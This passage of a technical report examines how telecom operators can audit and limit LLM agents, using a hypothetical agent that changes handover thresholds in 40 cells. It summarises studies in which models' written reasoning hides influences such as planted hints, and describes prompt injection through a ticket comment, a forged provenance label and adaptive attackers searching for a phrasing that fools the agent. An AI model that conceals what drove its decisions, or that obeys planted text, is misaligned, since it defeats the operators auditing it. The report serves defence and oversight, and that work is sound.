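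A counterfactual test changes one thing and runs the decision again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated such tests for single prompts. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from the model Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short function that returns a random number. To test whether the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error, the investigating software renamed them "a" and "b", and the error then appeared in 1 of 30 responses. A full investigation of 5 to 15 such edits cost about $1 to $2, which is affordable for a disputed network change.

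The same study tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. None helped another model predict which edits would change the behaviour any better than it could from the transcript alone. The tools often detected both the edited feature and the behaviour but rarely indicated that one caused the other. For now, an operator learns more by testing the edit than by inspecting the model's internals.

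*Causal Agent Replay* extends counterfactual tests to agents. It alters one step, reruns the rest of the task many times and measures how the outcomes change. Shah validated it only on synthetic models with planted causes.

### Why a model's own account can be false

The easiest way to get an explanation for an LLM's action is to ask the model. It generates its answer the same way it generates a diagnosis, as text that fits its input, and nothing guarantees that this text matches the calculation that led to the action. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can influence the answer, so it is more informative than an explanation written afterwards, but it can still omit factors that affected the decision.

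Researchers test whether models disclose what influenced their answers by planting a hint or a false justification and checking whether the model mentions it. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question shifts a reasoning model's answers even when its written reasoning never mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models followed a misleading hint. In more than half of these cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the final answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted false justifications into models' reasoning, such as one for leaving Einstein out of an answer. These changed the answers, but the models did not disclose their influence.

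The exact rates are uncertain. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that the measured mismatch between agents' stated and actual decisions varied tenfold depending on how software extracted the stated decision from the text. These experiments also used general questions and tasks, not network faults, but they do show that a real influence on a decision can go unmentioned.

A comment planted in a ticket might lead the agent to lower the threshold for the 40 cells, while the agent's explanation cites only load figures. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that operators increasingly use written reasoning as an audit log, and that this is unsound if the reasoning doesn't reflect the computation. An attacker can exploit this by steering an agent to a chosen conclusion through reasoning that looks coherent.

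Engineers can still use explanations as leads when looking for faults. When the agent attributes its choice to a runbook, an engineer can read the runbook and rerun the case without it in the input. Written reasoning can also expose a bad inference. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* found that agents generally carried out the decisions they stated but failed to draw correct conclusions from their own reasoning. An engineer might therefore find that the agent noted a failed neighbouring site but still diagnosed a crowd as the cause.

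Training may make self-reports more reliable. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, and the models improved on cases they had not seen. Training them to give open-ended explanations had mixed results.

### A decision record for the 40 cells

A decision record stores enough information for someone else to reconstruct one decision without querying the model. The example below uses invented values for change request CR-2190, which a manager approved before a concert.

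| Field | What to store | Entry for the 40 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Record number, time, hash of the previous record | D-5518, 18:12 |
| Input data | Source, time of measurement, pointer to the values | Average load 91%, base stations, 18:05; neighbouring cells 40% free, network inventory, 17:00 |
| Model and prompt | Exact versions, sampling settings, tool descriptions | Model build 14, prompt 9, temperature 0.2 |
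| Retrieved documents | Identifier, version, signature result, level of trust | Runbook RB-31 version 6, signed; customer ticket 88412, untrusted |
| Tool calls | Name, arguments, time, output or error | Nine queries and one change request, no errors |
| Proposal | Equipment, old and new values, duration, expected effect | 40 cells, 6 to 3 decibels, three hours, load below 80% |
| Checks | Version of each check, data it used, result | Policy gate, rules version 22, passed; digital twin, 17:00 copy, passed |
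| Approver | Role, decision, time, the screen the person saw | Network manager, CR-2190 approved at 14:20 for 18:00 to 22:00 |
| Executed change | Values read back from the equipment | 3 decibels in all 40 cells at 18:13 |
| Measured outcome | Later measurements beside the expected effect | Load 74% at 18:45; 2.4% of calls dropped in neighbouring cells since 18:15 |
| Reversal | Trigger, restored values, time | Over 2% dropped for 30 minutes; 6 decibels restored at 18:46 |

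Bilal and colleagues set a shorter minimum: the policy version, the evidence and its source, tool calls and their outputs, proposed and executed changes, and the results of the checks that permitted the action. An operator also needs the model version, because the provider may have replaced the model by the time a decision is disputed, and the measured outcome, because a permitted change can fail. Bilal and colleagues also recommend logging an approver's acceptance, modification, rejection, override and emergency bypass as separate events, so that a bypass isn't mistaken for a normal approval.

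Suppose the next morning the radio team blames the model for the dropped calls. The agent's maintainers reply that a manager approved the change. The support team suspects ticket 88412, because the agent's summary lists the customer complaints in that ticket as the main reason for the change.

The values read back at 18:13 show what the system did. CR-2190 covers the same cells, setting and time, so the change was allowed. The input data contains the same stale copy as in the earlier digital-twin example. Its spare-capacity figure dates from 17:00, before the carrier repair that the maintenance log records at 17:40. The twin used that copy too, so it passed the change.

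This suggests that the old figure may have driven the decision, but doesn't prove it. Engineers rebuild the agent's inputs on a test system that intercepts every tool call and run the case 30 times under each of three conditions.

| Input | Runs that propose 3 decibels |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 27 of 30 |
| Ticket removed | 26 of 30 |
| Spare capacity corrected | 4 of 30 |

In this hypothetical result, the ticket had little effect on the proposal, regardless of what is in the agent's summary. A different model given the same stale capacity figure might well have made the same proposal, so the age limit on the digital twin's data should also cover the agent's capacity figures.

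The tests identify a technical cause, but not who is responsible. Bilal and colleagues assign responsibility to the deployment's owner, who decided how much authority to grant and how to design the checks.

### Why a replay can differ from the original

The engineers ran each case 30 times because replaying a prompt once may not reproduce the original output. An LLM usually picks each token at random from a set of likely ones, so two runs can diverge early and end in different proposals. A hosted model's output can vary even with this randomness turned off. The provider may have changed the model, the document store may return a newer runbook, and a live query will return the current load.

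The server can also hold information that the prompt lacks, because it caches the results of earlier calculations to save time. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which an agent abandoned a line of work and its software removed the text of that work from the prompt. The cached results still changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured how misleading a careful replay can be. They saved the state of a simulated task at 24 points, restored each saved copy several times, and continued with a fixed procedure instead of an LLM. The simulation made tools fail at random. The restored copies always agreed with each other but differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state lacked the current position in the sequence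 of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every replay matched the original run.

Agreement among replays of a decision is weak evidence that they match what originally happened. An operator should store the original output and compare it with an unedited replay before changing any inputs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend reporting the measured rate of agreement alongside any claim about causes. If an exact match is impossible, as it often is with hosted models, the operator has to compare how often each outcome occurs over many runs.

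### Auditing state transfers in long-running agents

The record of a single decision may still not show what led to it if the agent has been running for days. Such an agent shortens old conversation to make room for new text, saves notes to memory, and passes work to other agents. Each of these steps can lose or corrupt information before any tool call.

Shah and Kathrotia propose recording these steps, which they call state transfers. They distinguish four places where an agent's information sits: the model's current input, the session history, long-term memory, and the outside system the agent acts on. Their design records eight kinds of transfer, including reading data, summarising old text, saving to memory, acting, rolling back and delegating. Each record identifies the input, the output, where the information came from and how far the operator trusts it.

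They look for three kinds of failure. A transfer may admit unchecked content, such as a hostile log line. It may also lose information when text is rewritten. In one study they cite, software that summarised old text kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints, so an instruction to leave the cells around a hospital alone might be lost halfway through the evening. Finally, a rollback may restore the radio settings but leave a note in the agent's memory that the change worked.

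To test the design, they built a prototype and ran 240 multi-step tasks, half of them with a planted fault.

| Records available | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard software traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| State transfers, checked by ordinary code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| State transfers, with model-based checks added | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

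Without the fields that link each output to its inputs, the last figure in the final row fell to 48.3%. These links let an auditor trace a bad threshold back through a memory note to the ticket it came from.

The near-perfect scores probably overstate how well the design works, because Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault that the design records. They did not test it on live production systems. Still, the comparison shows that even a complete log of tool calls lacks the information needed to trace many faults.

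Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes. Seven of the eight kinds took about 12 to 22 microseconds to write, and records of summaries took 82, so speed is no reason for an operator to skip them. They suggest recording actions and approvals first, then adding the origin of each input, the content before and after each summarization, and finally the links between rollbacks and the server's cache.

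### Protecting the record

Someone who causes an outage, or takes over an agent, has a motive to alter the log. A hash chain makes alterations visible. Software calculates a fingerprint of each record together with the previous fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the new record, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins the two pieces of data. If someone changes the neighbouring cells' drop rate in record 5,518 from 2.4% to 0.4%, the fingerprints of that record and every later one no longer match.

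An administrator who controls the whole store could change a record and recalculate every later fingerprint, or delete the newest records. The operator should therefore sign the latest fingerprint at short intervals and send it to a system with different administrators. Shah and Kathrotia describe a tool, Agent Flight Recorder, that can publish such fingerprints on a public ledger. In tests on synthetic data, it detected edited, deleted and reordered records.

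A hash chain can't detect a record that was false when it was written, so the agent should not have permission to write to the log. Instead, the code around the model records each transfer, the policy gate records its own decisions, and the management system records the values it reads back. An investigator can then compare records from separate systems. Shah and Kathrotia assume that the code around the model is sound, and they don't solve the problem of attackers flooding the log with events or steering the agent to a tool whose use isn't logged.

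The software itself must also label each item with its origin. In one cited study, a single planted line imitating a provenance label caused a simple check to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Linking each result to the tool call that produced it fixed this problem.

Copying all the telemetry into every record would take too much storage. The record can instead hold the query, the time, a pointer to the stored data and a hash of the result, which together take about half a megabyte per thousand transfers. The hash can verify a surviving copy of the data but can't restore deleted data, so the operator has to keep the underlying data for as long as it may need to explain the decision. The operator also has to keep any text that fed an agent's long-term memory for as long as that memory exists.

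Decision records can also reveal subscribers' identities. Bilal and colleagues warn that rare events can identify people even in anonymised telemetry. Software should omit identities from these records, as it should from prompts, unless the decision depends on them.

If a record must refer to a particular subscriber, an ordinary hash of the phone number offers little protection, because an attacker can hash every possible number and look for a match. A keyed hash is safer because computing it also requires a secret key, which the operator stores elsewhere. Full tickets and transcripts belong in an encrypted store that logs who opens them and why. If each subscriber's data has its own encryption key, the operator can destroy that key when the retention period ends, which makes the data unreadable but leaves the hash chain intact.

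### Who reads the records

A common objection to explanations and audit records is that nobody will read them until after an outage, when they can help explain it but are too late to prevent it. Agents can produce thousands of records a day, and engineers who already skim approval requests are unlikely to study logs of changes that seem to have worked.

Automated review partly answers the objection. Ordinary code can scan every record and flag an executed value that differs from the approved one, a missing approval, a check that used old data, or an outcome nobody measured. In the example, a rule comparing the capacity figure's age with the maintenance log would have flagged the decision at 18:12, before the first dropped call.

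Safety rules can check an agent's logs reliably only if the logs are complete. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that applied general safety rules to existing agent logs. The rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the logs lacked approvals and timestamps. At that rate, engineers would soon ignore the alerts.

An LLM can review free text that rules can't process, but it is a weak reviewer. Bilal and colleagues cite another study in which models without special training found at most 49% of the cases where an agent had failed to do something required of it. An LLM judge can also be misled by the same text that misled the agent. Bilal and colleagues would use LLM judges only as an additional signal.

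People should therefore read every flagged record and a random sample of the rest, since a sample can reveal faults for which nobody has written a rule. Bilal and colleagues suggest audits in which staff reconstruct the reasons for a past change. Each month, an operator could give one record, such as D-5518, to an engineer who was not on duty at the time and ask what happened, whether it was allowed and what to test next. If the engineer has to ask the agent, the record is missing a field. An auditor certifying the network's autonomy level would need the same evidence.

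## Deciding how much the system may do alone

An engineer with a complete record of a decision can judge that one change afterward. Letting the agent make the next change without approval requires evidence from many decisions, and more evidence if the agent could do more harm.

### The assurance contract

Bilal and colleagues arrange their levels of agent authority, each with its own read tools, write tools and gates, as the rungs of a ladder. For each rung $k$ they write an operational assurance contract, a list of what must be in place before an agent works there:

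$$C_k = (T_k, R_k, G_k, U_k, B_k)$$

Here $T_k$ is the set of permitted tools, $R_k$ is the evidence the agent must collect before it concludes or acts, and $G_k$ is the set of gates. $U_k$ covers rollout, rollback and audit, and $B_k$ sets budgets for cost, time, uncertainty and risk. Because drafting and applying a change are separate permissions, $T_k$ has three parts:

$$T_k = T_k^{\text{read}} \cup T_k^{\text{propose}} \cup T_k^{\text{execute}}$$

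Once the agent has even one tool in the last group, verification, rollout, rollback and audit become binding conditions.

The system can have one of four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a copilot searches and summarises. Next, an analyst runs diagnostic queries and tracks several possible causes. At the third level, a planner-executor drafts changes and applies a limited set of approved ones. At the highest, a closed-loop controller acts continuously within a narrow range, with automatic rollback.

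An assessor can check compliance with the contract from the agent's records, which should show that the agent collected the required evidence, stayed within its budgets, passed the gate before every executed action, and followed the rollout and audit rules. TM Forum's autonomy levels describe how much of the work the system does, whereas the contract sets the conditions that must hold before the system may do it. Bilal and colleagues present the contract as a design template and do not claim that every part of it has been validated.

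### Where the evidence runs out

The survey behind the contract draws on 185 sources, but only 28 directly evaluate an LLM on network or IT operations. Thirteen of the 28 describe operational systems, which the reviewers sorted by rung.

| Rung | Systems | Where their developers evaluated them |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1 | In connection with a production system |
| Analyst | 7 | Five in connection with production systems, one in a controlled setting, one as an early live prototype |
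| Planner-executor | 5 | One in an operational case, four in controlled settings |
| Closed-loop controller | 0 | None |

The evidence for planner-executors is weaker than one would expect from five studies. One study had an agent perform 150 Linux administration tasks inside a sealed software container, and another generated and ran repair scripts for faults in web services. None of the five tested the whole sequence of proposing a change, verifying it independently, executing it and rolling it back, and none included an independently assessed rollback.

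Thirteen systems are too few to support percentages, and no second reviewer coded them independently. Companies also run agents they never describe publicly. The Level 4 validations for NBN Co and others suggest that some operators already run unattended repairs, but most such audits rely on evidence the operator submits. Newer models probably diagnose faults better than those in the survey, but better diagnosis does not provide a tested rollback. An operator that wants unattended changes will have to produce most of the evidence itself.

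### Promoting and demoting the 40-cell agent

The agent in the original example can draft a handover change but not apply it. That puts it between the analyst and the planner-executor, so it makes sense to split the planner-executor rung in two. The table shows the contract applied to the 40 cells.

| Rung | Tools added | Evidence to collect | Gate | Rollout and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search runbooks, read load figures | Source and time of each figure | Removes subscriber identities | Fixed number of queries |
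| Analyst | Query neighbouring sites, compare causes | A test that could disprove the favoured cause | Stops the agent if the evidence conflicts | Report that includes rejected causes |
| Drafter | File a proposed threshold | Current settings and recent spare capacity | Checks the cells, value and duration | One open draft per cluster |
| Executor with approval | Request an approved change | Digital-twin result, rollback plan | Matches the call to a signed approval | Earlier trial in 5 cells, automatic reversal |
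| Closed loop | Request changes under a standing approval | The same evidence, refreshed before each change | Allows 3 to 6 decibels in these cells only | Two changes an evening, monthly audit |

An operator should write down the conditions for moving between levels of autonomy before the agent starts work, when nobody has a successful pilot to defend. The following conditions are a reasonable starting point.

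| Move | Promote when | Demote when |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot to analyst | Engineers compare 100 summaries with the original records and find no important omission | A summary hides an alarm that would have changed the diagnosis |
| Analyst to drafter | The agent diagnoses 200 past cases as well as duty engineers do, and hands over when testers remove the deciding evidence | Accuracy on the daily reference cases falls below a set limit |
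| Drafter to executor | Engineers review 381 drafts in a row without finding a serious fault, and testers cannot get an unauthorised call through the gate | A draft contains a serious fault, or the model, prompt or tools change |
| Executor to closed loop | A further 381 approved changes cause no serious harm, and staff have rehearsed every rollback | A rollback fails, a record is missing, or the agent requests something outside its remit |

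The number 381 comes from the calculation below, which puts the true fault rate under 1% after that many cases without a fault. If the cluster is congested on two evenings a week, collecting 381 cases takes more than three and a half years. Fifty similar clusters would supply them in about four weeks, but the pooled result would be weak evidence about a cluster with an unusual layout or a hospital in the middle.

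Software should demote the agent automatically, but the person who owns the deployment should sign off on any promotion. An attacker may try to trigger a demotion, for instance by planting text that makes the agent request a forbidden tool. Such a demotion slows the operator somewhat, so the operator needs enough engineers on duty to take over the agent's work.

Authority can also differ by action. The same agent might restore the normal threshold of 6 decibels on its own but need approval to lower it. Bilal and colleagues' rule is that an agent at any level of autonomy must ask when two different changes pass every check but send traffic along different paths, because the request is then ambiguous. For example, "Relieve the congestion" might mean moving phones to the eastern neighbours or to the western ones. If both changes pass, the agent should ask which the engineer wants and record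 the answer.

They also suggest a score for deciding whether a particular change $\Delta$ may proceed:

$$\text{Risk}(\Delta) = \alpha\,\text{Blast}(\Delta) + \beta\,\text{Novelty}(\Delta) + \gamma\,(1 - \text{Coverage}(\Delta))$$

Blast estimates how much of the network the change could affect, novelty measures how far the change is from those known to be safe, and coverage measures how well the tests check the settings it modifies. The operator chooses the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

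A weighted sum can let a good history offset a large danger. Suppose each term runs from 0 to 1, the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the gate allows scores up to 0.5. A change that could take down the whole core has a blast radius of 1. If similar changes have gone well, its novelty might be 0.1, and with a coverage of 0.8 it scores 0.49 and passes. Rogers made much the same mistake when earlier successes lowered the risk rating of the change that took down its network. The blast radius therefore needs its own limit, which Bilal and colleagues include among their example conditions for IT services.

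### What a clean test shows

Suppose testers run the agent or its gate $n$ times and see no failures. The true failure rate $p$ could still be above zero. The Wilson interval, a standard range for an uncertain proportion, has its limits where the observed rate $\hat{p}$ and the true rate satisfy

$$(\hat{p} - p)^2 = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{n}$$

With no failures, $\hat{p}$ is 0. Dividing both sides by $p$ leaves $p = z^2(1-p)/n$, and solving for $p$ gives the upper bound:

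$$p_{\max} = \frac{z^2}{n + z^2}$$

For a 95% interval, $z$ is 1.96 and $z^2$ is about 3.84, so the 240 attacks in *NetInjectBench* give a bound of $3.84/243.84$, or 1.58%. Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean trials needed for any bound.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Failures in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 50 |
| 1.58% | 240 | About 16 |
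| 1% | 381 | 10 |
| 0.1% | About 3,840 | 1 |
| 0.01% | About 38,400 | 0.1 |

Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many trials. An agent that makes 200 proposals a day could still make three bad ones a day at a rate of 1.58%, or one every five days at 0.1%. A single failure raises the number of trials needed for a 0.1% bound to about 5,700. Testers should fix the number of trials in advance, because continuing until the result looks good makes the bound too low.

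Finding 3,840 different test cases is usually harder than running them, which takes 32 hours on one machine at 30 seconds each. The cases need to differ because the formula assumes independent trials. Running one planted ticket a thousand times mostly measures the model's randomness on that ticket. Similarly, if the three models in *NetInjectBench* had always succeeded or failed together, its 240 results would amount to 80 trials, and the bound would be 4.6%.

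For rare events, Bilal and colleagues recommend reporting the number of opportunities for failure with a cautious interval, and never claiming zero risk. They also treat policy violations as a hard limit, so a high diagnostic score cannot make up for a violation.

### Why the bound fails against an attacker who adapts

The calculation estimates the average failure rate over the kinds of case in the test. That suits ordinary faults, since tomorrow's congestion will probably resemble last month's. An attacker looks for the case where the system does worst. If $f(a)$ is the chance that attack $a$ succeeds and testers draw their attacks from a collection $D$, the two quantities are

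$$\text{average} = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}[f(a)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{worst case} = \max_a f(a)$$

Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 always fools the agent and the rest never do, so the average failure rate is 0.01%. Testers who draw 3,840 phrasings at random have a 68% chance of missing the one that fools it, in which case they will correctly report that the average is below 0.1%. But an attacker who finds that phrasing will succeed every time they use it. They may find it by watching how the agent responds or by practising on a copy of the same model.

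More random trials don't close this gap. Skilled testers who can revise their attacks give better evidence, provided they report how long they tried and what they could see. An assessor learns more from "no success in 200 hours, with full access to the prompt" than from a success rate, though the result still doesn't show how much a better-funded attacker could achieve.

For deliberate attacks, the operator should therefore decide how much authority to give the agent based on the worst action the controls outside the model would allow. If an attacker took full control of the closed-loop agent, the gate would confine it to thresholds of 3 to 6 decibels in 40 cells. Under the earlier assumptions about call volumes, doubling the drop rate in those cells would cause about 180 extra dropped calls in three hours. The operator can decide whether to accept that loss. If the same credentials covered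 4,000 cells, the loss would be a hundred times larger, however well the model had done in its tests.

### The dispute over pace

*Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* argues for making LLMs the "cognitive operating system" of the radio network, with the aim of reaching Level 5. Its case rests on three weaknesses of today's specialised models:

- Each model pursues its own objective. An rApp that saves energy and an xApp that maximises use of the spectrum can undo each other's work, and the network may oscillate.
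- A model trained on past data can fail badly in conditions it has never met, and it has no means of looking for further information.
- Operators express their goals in ordinary language, which engineers then have to translate into numerical targets.

In the paper's example, a routing loop elsewhere in the network causes a cell to lose packets without raising an alarm. A model that receives only radio signals can't find the cause. An agent could combine logs, measurements and manuals, then write a fix, reroute the traffic and book a maintenance visit.

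To address the objection that LLMs are too slow for radio control, the paper proposes running large models in the non-real-time controller and small ones in the near-real-time controller, and leaving millisecond scheduling to the existing specialised models.

Conflicting models need something to arbitrate between them, but fixed priorities or a single owner for each setting can also do that. The argument from unfamiliar conditions is more persuasive, but it needs a test of LLMs on unfamiliar radio faults, and the paper's experiment only measured the token savings from TeleMCP. When the agent received all the test logs in its prompt, the prompt overflowed and every prediction was wrong. That is a good reason to structure the data, but it doesn't show that an agent can run a network.

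Bilal and colleagues are more cautious. They think an LLM is rarely the right component to decide what is true about a network's state. They would use it to direct the workflow by turning requests into queries, passing evidence to verifiers and drafting small changes, while specialised control software handles fast adaptation. By default, they would give the system broad read access and narrow write access, and let it act unattended only on low-impact changes that have strong verification. The catalogue design of Racedo and colleagues restricts the LLM further, to interpreting the request.

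Caution also has drawbacks. An LLM confined to a catalogue of known faults may add little where engineers most need help, because scripts and optimisers often handle those faults already. Waiting for people also prolongs outages. But some of the benefits of an LLM don't require write access. An agent that only read records might have shortened the Rogers team's 14-hour search for the cause of its outage, provided it could still reach those records.

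The two sides agree that LLMs should not make millisecond decisions, that the specialised models should stay, and that software should verify what an LLM produces. They disagree about whether an LLM may rewrite the goals and limits of faster controllers, and about what should happen when a fault matches no tested procedure. One side would let the agent devise and carry out a repair in that case because its flexibility is most useful there, while the other would have it call an engineer because such faults have the least test evidence.

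An experiment could narrow the dispute by giving unfamiliar faults to an agent acting alone and to an engineer advised by the same agent, adding an adaptive attacker, and comparing repair times, harm and successful rollbacks. No system in the survey by Bilal and colleagues had undergone a test close to this one.

### What operators and their trade body want

The operators quoted in TelecomTV's article on trusting AI to run networks are not asking for a halt. Terje Jensen, a security officer at Telenor, says plans should change as new information arrives. Telenor has tried frontier models on its software and found vulnerabilities, not all of them critical. It is asking suppliers to report flaws before a patch exists so that it can take other precautions. It is also reviewing whether its recovery plans cover the new threats. T-Mobile US's technology chief, John Saw, says the company is investing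 more in how it monitors and reacts to AI. Jeremy Legg of AT&T warns that third-party software and agents create risks that no operator can solve alone.

These statements concern monitoring, suppliers and recovery. They don't specify which network decisions an agent may take alone, so they are compatible with either side of the research dispute. Companies can also face internal pressure to move quickly. One operator's chief AI officer told Newman (*Why trust and assurance are key to AI success*) that boards seemed willing to accept any risk in exchange for a press release about AI.

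TM Forum, which promotes the autonomy levels, now treats trust as separate from a network's level. *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* (Daws, 2026) reports that the organization is urging operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions. Guy Lupo, who leads its work on trustworthy AI, told TelecomTV, "You can be at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted." Many operators have time to prepare, since research conducted with TM Forum for the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks* found an average autonomy level of 1.9 across network domains.

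### Claimed and evidenced trust

TM Forum and IBM surveyed one AI decision-maker at each of 130 operators. Newman, TM Forum's chief analyst, reports that 72% were confident their AI was trustworthy, while 14% of all operators could produce evidence that an outsider could review. TM Forum (2026) gave the same 14% in its June announcement, but Developing Telecoms' *TM Forum* (2026), a news report on the speech that presented the survey, gives 18%.

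The original figure is 14%. The 18% figure may be a count reported as a percentage, since 14% of 130 operators is 18. Those 18 are also about a fifth of the roughly 94 confident respondents, which matches Newman's "around one in five". The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, because even if the 130 were a random sample, the 95% range around 14% would run from about 9% to 21%.

The survey tested whether operators were deploying AI faster than they could govern it. According to Newman, deployment and governance moved roughly in step. The gap was between having rules and showing that systems follow them. Operators under strict national rules tended to manage AI risk better, but the rules may not be the cause, since those operators may also be larger or better funded.

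Without evidence, an operator cannot show a regulator or its own board why an agent should have more authority, even if the system is safe. Newman argues that auditors' attestations will not work for autonomous systems and that operators need software that gathers evidence continuously.

In October 2026 TM Forum announced a Trustworthy AI Governance Certification, developed with the consultancy Accenture and supported by ServiceNow and Amazon Web Services. Ten operators are founding participants. According to TelecomTV, the certification's requirements cover policy, people, process and platform controls. Operators must provide evidence of how they implemented these controls and how well they work.

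Lupo says an operator should be able to answer, for example, where a model came from, what instructions it received, which agent took an action and whether that agent had permission. He also warns that logs may not be enough to reconstruct a decision. An operator that keeps decision records like D-5518 would already have much of this information.

TelecomTV's *What's up with… TM Forum, Etisalat, telco capex* reports that the programme will also validate "trust levels" and train staff. Operators may wait some time for a certificate, since Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture* describes a multi-year collaboration that "will result in" one. The partners also sell consulting, software and cloud services to the companies that will seek certification. Before relying on a certificate, an assessor should ask which agent and which actions it covers,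 whether testers attacked the system, and whether the certificate lapses when the model changes.

TM Forum tried out some controls at an October event in Dallas, where more than 200 developers in 40 teams worked on a simulated autonomous telecom environment. The winning team, from Infosys, stopped operations that crossed preset limits and passed the decision to a person. The teams made more than 35,000 model calls under such controls, which shows that the controls can run at some volume but not how well they resist an attacker.

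Some operators are using a more general standard. WAM's *etisalat UAE becomes first telecom operator in MENA region to achieve international* (2026) reports that etisalat UAE was certified to ISO/IEC 42001 in October, after an independent assessment by LRQA. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI, including risk assessments, human oversight and monitoring. Certification is useful evidence that someone is responsible for the 40-cell agent, but it doesn't establish that the agent's limits are right.

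### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III, as adopted in 2024, includes in this category AI meant to be a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. That infrastructure includes public telecom networks, but not every AI system in them is a safety component. The Act's recitals describe safety components as those that protect physical infrastructure, or people's health and safety, but aren't necessary for the system to function, such as fire-alarm controls in a cloud computing centre. The recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity.

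An agent that adjusts handovers to relieve congestion therefore probably falls outside the high-risk category, as does one that only detects intrusions. The classification is less clear if the agent's failure could block emergency calls, because the Act's definition also covers components whose malfunction endangers people. An operator should get legal advice on this before the agent reaches the executor rung, and record the reasoning.

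If the agent is high-risk, the operator must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation and keep its logs for at least six months. An operator that builds the agent itself may also take on the provider's duties, which include risk management, technical documentation and cybersecurity.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed the compliance dates for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Duties for the uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. TM Forum's June announcement gave the earlier date, August 2026.

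NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, matters sooner. It covers providers of public telecom networks of any size and takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by October 2024. Several missed the deadline, so an operator has to check the status of the law in each country. The directive requires risk management that includes incident handling, business continuity and supply-chain security. Senior management must approve and oversee these measures.

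NIS2 has no separate rules for AI agents, but its definition of an incident doesn't require an attacker. If an agent wrongly isolates thousands of customers, the operator may have to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. An operator that can't reconstruct the agent's decision will struggle to explain the cause in time.

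Most technical guidance on AI security is voluntary. ETSI's EN 304 223, which sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems, became a European Standard in January 2026. Its 13 principles cover the stages from design to disposal and include supply-chain security, testing, monitoring and human responsibility. An operator can use the standard to check its programme for gaps, but meeting it does not by itself prove compliance with the AI Act.

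NIST, the US standards agency, published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. The voluntary profile applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. An operator running the 40-cell agent most needs the guidance on securing AI systems, and one that automates its response to intrusions needs all three.

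ITU-T, the standards arm of the UN's telecom agency, issues Recommendations that bind an operator only where national law or a contract adopts them. Its technical reports impose no duties. 3GPP is studying 6G in Release 20, and its studies end in reports that equipment makers don't have to follow. It plans the first 6G specifications for Release 21, so an operator buying an agent today can't rely on 6G security rules for protection.

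An operator can make any of these documents binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract. When buying the 40-cell agent, the operator could require conformity with EN 304 223, notice before any model change, access for its own testers, and records in a format it can read without the supplier's software.
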